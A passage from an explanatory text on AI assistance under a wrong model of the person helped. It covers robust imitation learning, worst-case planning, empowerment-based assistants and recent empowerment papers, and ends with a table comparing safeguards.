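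In their main example, one action leads to a good outcome, worth 1 on every later step, and another to a bad outcome, worth −1. The expert always tries for the good outcome. Suppose that the attempt leads to the bad outcome 10% of the time in the expert's environment but always works in the learner's. The learner sees only which outcomes the expert reached, and tries to reach the same ones equally often. Since its attempts at the good outcome never fail, it deliberately chooses the bad one 10% of the time.

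In Viano and colleagues' method, the learner assumes that an opponent sometimes takes control and makes the worst possible move. If the opponent takes control 10% of the time, its moves explain every bad outcome, and the learner itself always chooses the good outcome.

They also prove a general limit on how much a mismatch can cost a standard learner:

loss ≤ γ × (largest reward) × (mismatch) / (1 − γ)².

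The mismatch is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each result, for whichever action differs most. Here it is 0.2, because one probability falls by 0.1 and the other rises by 0.1. With γ at 0.95, the formula allows a loss of up to 76, but the best and worst policies differ by only 38, and the learner loses 3.8. The formula is too loose to be reassuring when the learner has to plan far ahead.

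In tests on five kinds of grid, the standard method did worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust method stayed close to the best possible performance. When there was little mismatch, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one because it was more cautious. These comparisons favour the robust method somewhat, because Viano and colleagues reported its results with the best of four settings for the opponent's strength. A setting that was too weak gave little protection, and one that was too strong made the learner a little too cautious. To choose a good setting, a designer needs a rough idea of how large the mismatch is.

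This set contains different environments, but an assistant could use a set of models of how the agent decides in the same way. It would have to decide what "worst" means. In the now-or-tomorrow example, suppose the assistant considers it possible either that the item is worth 3 and the agent is biased towards the present, or that the item is worth 0.75 and the agent has no bias. The assistant can set a default that the agent never changes, or leave the agent to choose.

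| What the assistant does | Average if the item is worth 3 | Average if it is worth 0.75 | Lowest average | Largest regret | Most the agent could lose compared with no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes "now" the default | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.76 |
| Makes "tomorrow" the default | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Leaves the agent to choose | 1.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.24 | 0 |

An assistant that wants the highest guaranteed average chooses "now". One that wants to limit regret chooses "tomorrow". One that wants to be sure it won't make things worse does nothing. All three plan for the worst case with the same two models, so planning for the worst case still requires judging which mistakes matter most.

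The third rule seems the safest, but an assistant that follows it may hardly ever help, because the more agent models it considers, the more likely any given action is to do harm under at least one of them.

### Giving the agent more options

The last row of the table suggests that the assistant could instead rely less on knowing what the agent wants. It can offer advice that the agent is free to refuse, although the freedom to refuse gives little protection against bad advice that appeals to the agent's bias.

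Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, propose an assistant that doesn't infer a goal at all. It tries to increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much her actions can affect what happens. Formally,

empowerment = max over ways of choosing actions of [H(final state) − H(final state | actions)],

where H measures uncertainty. If nothing happens by chance, this is the logarithm of the number of different situations she can reach in a fixed number of steps. With base-2 logarithms, someone who can reach four rooms has an empowerment of 2, and someone who can reach eight has 3. A lever that sent her to one of the rooms at random would add nothing, because pulling it wouldn't let her choose where she ended up.

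In one of their examples, a robot controls four doors, and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer her goal wrongly concludes that she wants B, so it opens only B. An empowering robot opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because she can't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

Du and colleagues tested this on a grid with a simulated person surrounded by heavy blocks that the assistant could move. They ran 100 trials with different goals.

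| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers it from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

An assistant that considered every square as a possible goal did no better than one that considered only two wrong squares, even though its list always included the right goal. Both sometimes put a block on the goal while mistaken or unsure about where it was. The person then stood beside the block and waited, so the assistant learned nothing more. A real person would probably complain or point. When the blocks trapped the person in a corner instead, inferring the goal succeeded at least 90% of the time, so the advantage of empowerment depends on the layout.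 The person also took more steps with empowerment, nearly twice as many here as with an assistant that correctly inferred the goal.

They also tested the assistant with real people playing Lunar Lander, using a faster approximation that measures how varied the craft's possible future states are. The assistant learned to stabilise the craft, and people landed successfully more often. Reddy and colleagues' assistant also made the craft easier to keep stable, but by inferring what players believed about the physics.

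### What an empowering assistant still assumes

An assistant that tries to empower a person has to know what she can do. Du and colleagues' assistant assumed that the person could move to any free square next to her. An open door that she doesn't notice still adds to her calculated empowerment without helping her, like the cheaper peanuts that the shopper never saw.

The approach also relies on more options being better, or at least harmless. This can fail for someone like the woman who set out for the café and gave in to donuts. If an assistant opened another donut shop on her route, she would have one more place to go, but she would be more likely to miss the lunch she would have preferred. In the now-or-tomorrow example, both options are already available, so the assistant would have nothing to add and would not correct the agent's bias.

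Later methods learn from the person's behaviour without inferring her reward. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant by having it act alongside a person, or a program standing in for one. The assistant learns which future states tend to follow from which actions. It earns a higher reward when knowing the person's action as well as its own makes the future easier to predict. This rewards it for leaving her in situations where her choices affect what happens. But if the stand-in doesn't behave like a real person, the assistant will learn which of the stand-in's choices affect what happens, so training can still build in a wrong model of the person.

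An assumption about how people decide can also return in the argument that empowerment is useful. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) adapts a theorem from the earlier work and applies it to agents built on language models. If the agent cares enough about the distant future, then

average reward over possible goals ≥ (e/β) × √empowerment.

An assistant can increase an agent's empowerment without a theory of how the agent decides, but the proof that the agent will benefit assumes that the agent is Boltzmann-rational. The proof also guarantees a benefit only on average over goals, so an agent with an unusual goal could gain nothing.

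*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to assistants that help people write text or code. The assistant learns to write the predictable parts, such as routine code, and to leave important design decisions to the person. To build the training data, the method uses a language model to estimate the probability of each successive piece of a person's text, then keeps the longest continuation whose overall probability stays above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, it would keep four pieces with a probability of 0.95 each, because 0.95⁴ is 0.81, and stop before a fifth. If the next piece were an even choice between two designs, it would stop before that piece.

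The method still depends on predicting what the person will write, although the paper describes it as making no assumptions about her goal. If the language model assigns a high probability to the usual way of handling an error, the assistant will write that part for her, even if she had good reason to do something else. She can delete it if she notices. The method therefore replaces a model of what she wants with a model of which decisions she would want to make herself, and the second model can be wrong too.

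*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant trained to help a user can reduce a bystander's influence over what happens. In its example, the bystander's actions lead to different outcomes without the assistant, but all lead to the same outcome once the assistant is helping the user. A measure that covers only the user's options wouldn't show this loss.

Designers can combine these safeguards, because they fail in different circumstances. Du and colleagues point out that their goal-inferring assistant could have rescued the waiting person by switching to empowerment, which would have given it a reason to move the block off her goal. An assistant could also start by keeping someone's options open, and act on an inferred goal only after its predictions had been accurate in several kinds of situation.

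| Guard | Error it catches | Error it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating β as it goes | Behaviour that no goal on the list explains | A false goal that explains the behaviour well | Learns little from a careless person, and may need calibration on known goals |
| Testing predictions in new kinds of situation | A model that fits only the situations it learned from | A bias that predicts the same choices as a preference | Someone has to find or create those situations |
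| Tempered updating | Certainty after very few observations | A best-fitting answer that is wrong | Slower learning when the model is right |
| Planning for the worst case | Harm under any model in the set, as far as one action can limit it | Errors outside the set | Less help, and a choice about what counts as worst |
| Advice the agent can refuse | Bad advice that the agent recognises | Bad advice that appeals to the agent's own bias | The agent's time, and good advice refused |
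| Increasing the agent's options | A wrong or missing goal | Options the agent doesn't notice or uses badly, and harm to bystanders | Slower progress than with a correctly inferred goal |
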